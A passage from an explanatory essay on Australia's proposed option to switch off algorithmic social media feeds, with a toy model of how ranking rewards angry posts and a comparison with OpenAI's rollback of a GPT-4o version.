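Researchers have mostly questioned how much the choice would achieve. Angus and Nagappa see some merit in opt-in recommendations but point out that newest-first is also an algorithm, though a very simple one. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), researchers object that the choice is all or nothing. Someone who wants recommendations for recipes but not for politics would have to take both or neither. In Wilkes's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* (2026), experts at Macquarie University add that opting out of the feed doesn't stop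 the platform from profiling the user.

### What the new default could reach

If an Australian opts out, recommended posts from strangers would disappear from their opening screen, and any effect that depends on continuing to see those posts would end. Their follow list would stay, as it did on X, so they may still see posts from accounts that recommendations led them to years ago. The platform may also keep their stored profile, and the September statement doesn't require platforms to offer a reset tool.

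The people with the strongest habits may be the least likely to switch. In the US, 46 percent of people prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 percent to 38, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The algorithm may have given them that preference, or people who like recommendations may use social media more. In either case, a law based on choice will do the least for the people who spend the most time on these apps, unless the feed of followed accounts becomes the default for anyone who doesn't choose.

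### What ranking teaches the people who post

An opt-out also doesn't address how feeds affect the people who write the posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that research has focused too much on viewers. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. If this is right, experiments can find little effect on any one viewer's beliefs even as posts get worse overall.

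Good evidence supports the first step. For example, X's algorithm gave political activists extra reach in 2023. The second step, in which creators notice and adapt, is harder to establish. Clementson starts from the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram and the 2023 experiment on X, but these measured viewers rather than creators, so they are consistent with the argument but don't support it. The best evidence would come from following the same creators before and after a platform changes its ranking, and comparing them with similar creators on a platform that doesn't.

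A toy model shows why the second step matters so much for corrections. Start with a platform where 10 percent of posts are angry, and let the ranking give an angry post 1.5 times the reach of a calm one. In each round, creators adjust their output to match what got seen. The ratio of angry posts to calm ones is then multiplied by 1.5 every round:

| Share of angry posts | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
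|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the algorithmic feed | 10% | 46% | 86% |
| A fifth of viewing moves to a feed with no such advantage | 10% | 37% | 76% |
| Everyone leaves the algorithmic feed after round 5 | 10% | 46% | 46% |

In the second row, the advantage falls only from 1.5 to 1.4, so creators still do better by being angry, and people who opted out see angry posts whenever the accounts they follow write them. In the last row, the whole platform drops the algorithm, but the anger stays at the level it had reached because ending the reward for angry posts doesn't penalize them. If angry posts reached 10 percent fewer people than calm ones from then on, their share would take about 19 rounds to return to its starting level, almost four times as long as it took to rise.

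The model leaves out a lot, including that many creators have reputations to protect or simply write what they like. Readers may also share angry posts more than others however the feed ranks them, which would keep some of the reward for writing them. If anger is tiring to produce, creators might drop it faster than the model predicts once it stops being rewarded.

The Australian plan would also do little to change the incentives of creators whose audience is mostly abroad. For an American creator with 2 percent of their audience in Australia, the advantage of anger would fall only from 1.5 to 1.49 if every Australian opted out. Australian creators with a local audience would see a larger drop. But researchers quoted by Scimex noted that the September draft did not cover how recommenders promote a user's own posts. A person who opted out could still get the old rewards for their posts from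 users who had not opted out.

### The two corrections compared

| | GPT-4o rollback | Australia's feed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day, after less than a week of the bad version | A 12-month transition for the wider duty, after many years of algorithmic feeds |
| Who gets it | Every user | People over 16 who choose it |
| What it restores | The previous version of the model | No earlier feed; a new default built from today's follow lists |
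| Measurement of users | None reported in OpenAI's posts | None announced in the September statement |

OpenAI's speed probably did more to limit lasting effects than anything else about its response. As with the home energy reports, effects may fade faster when they have had less time to build. By this standard Australia is acting very late, but researchers still have time to survey people before its correction starts.

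The law may help them. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists data-access schemes and "sock puppet identities" among the bill's provisions on research. The latter are invented accounts, which researchers have already used to study YouTube. Platforms must also document their measures against risks of harm and make sure those measures keep working. But a critique from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, questions whether the duty extends in practice to risks to democracy and elections. If it doesn't, companies would have little reason to check whether the new feed changes anyone's politics.

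A platform could measure the notification's effect by sending it out in random order over a few months and comparing people who have received it with people still waiting. Comparing people who opt out with those who don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ to begin with. If the notification moves an extra 10 percent of people to the followed feed, and their use falls by 21 percent, as it did on Facebook in 2020, average use among everyone notified would fall by about 2.1 percent. A large platform could easily detect that in its own records. Changes in opinion would be harder to detect, because a shift of 0.12 SD among those who switch, as large as the one X's algorithm produced, would average 0.012 SD across everyone notified, too small for most surveys to find. Researchers interested in politics would do better to pay volunteers to use one feed or the other, as Gauthier and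 colleagues did, and to keep surveying them after the payments stop.
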